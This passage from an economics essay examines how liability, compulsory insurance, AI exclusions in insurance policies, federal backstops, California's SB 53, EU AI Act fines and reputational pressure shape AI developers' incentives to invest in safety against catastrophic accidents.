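| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to the side whose investment sets the total | Rise, at public expense |

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. This holds only if everyone can pay. If a small agency would go bankrupt after a serious accident, making a wealthy provider liable could change a great deal.

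Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. The model therefore applies better to bad advice from chatbots than to the $10 billion accident.

### What insurance could do

Liability cannot make the $1 billion developer pay $10 billion, but compulsory insurance could make it face the full risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss at cost would charge $100 million a year if the developer spent nothing on safety, and $20 million if it spent $32 million. The developer would then minimize its premium plus its safety spending, the same sum society wants to minimize. This works only if the insurer can observe the developer's safety measures, judge how much they reduce the risk, and pay the full loss.

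The insurance that developers can buy is much too small. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure conflicted. That is 3% of the loss in the example. Priced at cost, such a policy would have a premium of $3 million for this accident, so no discount on it could justify $32 million of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes a similar warning from Anthropic to its investors. According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. Setting money aside would help them pay, but no outside insurer would be pricing the risk.

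Insurers are also withdrawing coverage from ordinary businesses that use AI. Older liability policies did not mention AI and so often covered it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the organization that drafts the standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and produce thousands of identical claims at once.

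More and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. By August there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, and Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. Not all insurers have excluded AI, however. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI in September, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes British insurers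 that now cover it explicitly.

Excluding AI accidents from a firm's insurance can improve its incentives. If the old policy covered them at a price that didn't depend on the firm's precautions, the firm had little reason to take any. Without cover, it bears the loss itself, up to the value of its assets, and has more reason to demand a safer model from its provider. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' reluctance will push the industry toward clearer safety standards, and notes that insurers were similarly nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. But if a firm has few assets, the exclusion mostly leaves its victims without compensation.

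Insurance priced by risk would give firms more reason to reduce that risk. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point to owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better insurance rates. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Some insurers are trying this with AI. The startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring should also give Harbor far more information about a client than an application form would. Cowbell now sells small firms a separate policy for harm done by AI agents (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026).

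For the largest losses, Allen proposes a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with an industry fund and a limit on liability. A backstop would help victims and make insurers more willing to sell coverage, but it could also recreate the original problem. If the government covered losses above $1 billion for free, even a developer with $10 billion would have an expected loss of only $10 million and would spend nothing on safety. The government would need to charge for the backstop according to risk or require specific safety measures in return.

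### What current law adds

A safety rule can apply before any accident, so it does not depend on what a bankrupt firm can pay. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It does not make them compensate victims, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

A $1 million fine is too small to change the $1 billion developer's decision. Spending $32 million would reduce its own expected loss by $8 million, so doing what is best for society would cost it a net $24 million. The law may help more through the incident reports, which could eventually supply some of the data that insurers lack.

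The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which has much larger fines. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer had $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $150 million. Spending the $32 million would then be worthwhile if not spending it brought more than a 16% chance of the maximum fine. But a regulator would have to show that the developer had done too little, which is difficult when the code accepts descriptions of risk such as "moderate".

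### Do reputation and customers already do the job?

A firm may have plenty of reason to be careful without any new law. Customers leave after bad incidents, and employees and investors may too. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, even though the direct victim was another company.

This pressure can also reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose the $1 billion developer also loses $30 million a year to routine incidents that drive customers away, and the same safety spending reduces both risks at the same rate. Its expected loss is now $40 million, so it spends $14 million and halves the chance of the $10 billion accident, even though it would bear only a tenth of that loss.

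The argument works well for measures that prevent both kinds of harm. It applies much less to the filter in the earlier ranking, whose benefits go almost entirely to people who are not customers. Harm also damages a firm's reputation only if people notice it and know whom to blame. After a long quiet period, a firm's managers may conclude that they are spending too much. A loss of reputation also cannot cost shareholders more than the firm is worth.

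Investors mainly see how risks affect the firm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That is normal for a document meant to inform shareholders, but an investor could read all of it and still not know which safety measures protect outsiders.

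Competition can also put cautious firms at a disadvantage. In Tsoy's model, a safer product has lower costs, so safety helps a firm win customers. But Anthropic warned investors in a filing that added safety testing could weaken its competitive position. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. A standard that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, if regulators could enforce it against all of them.
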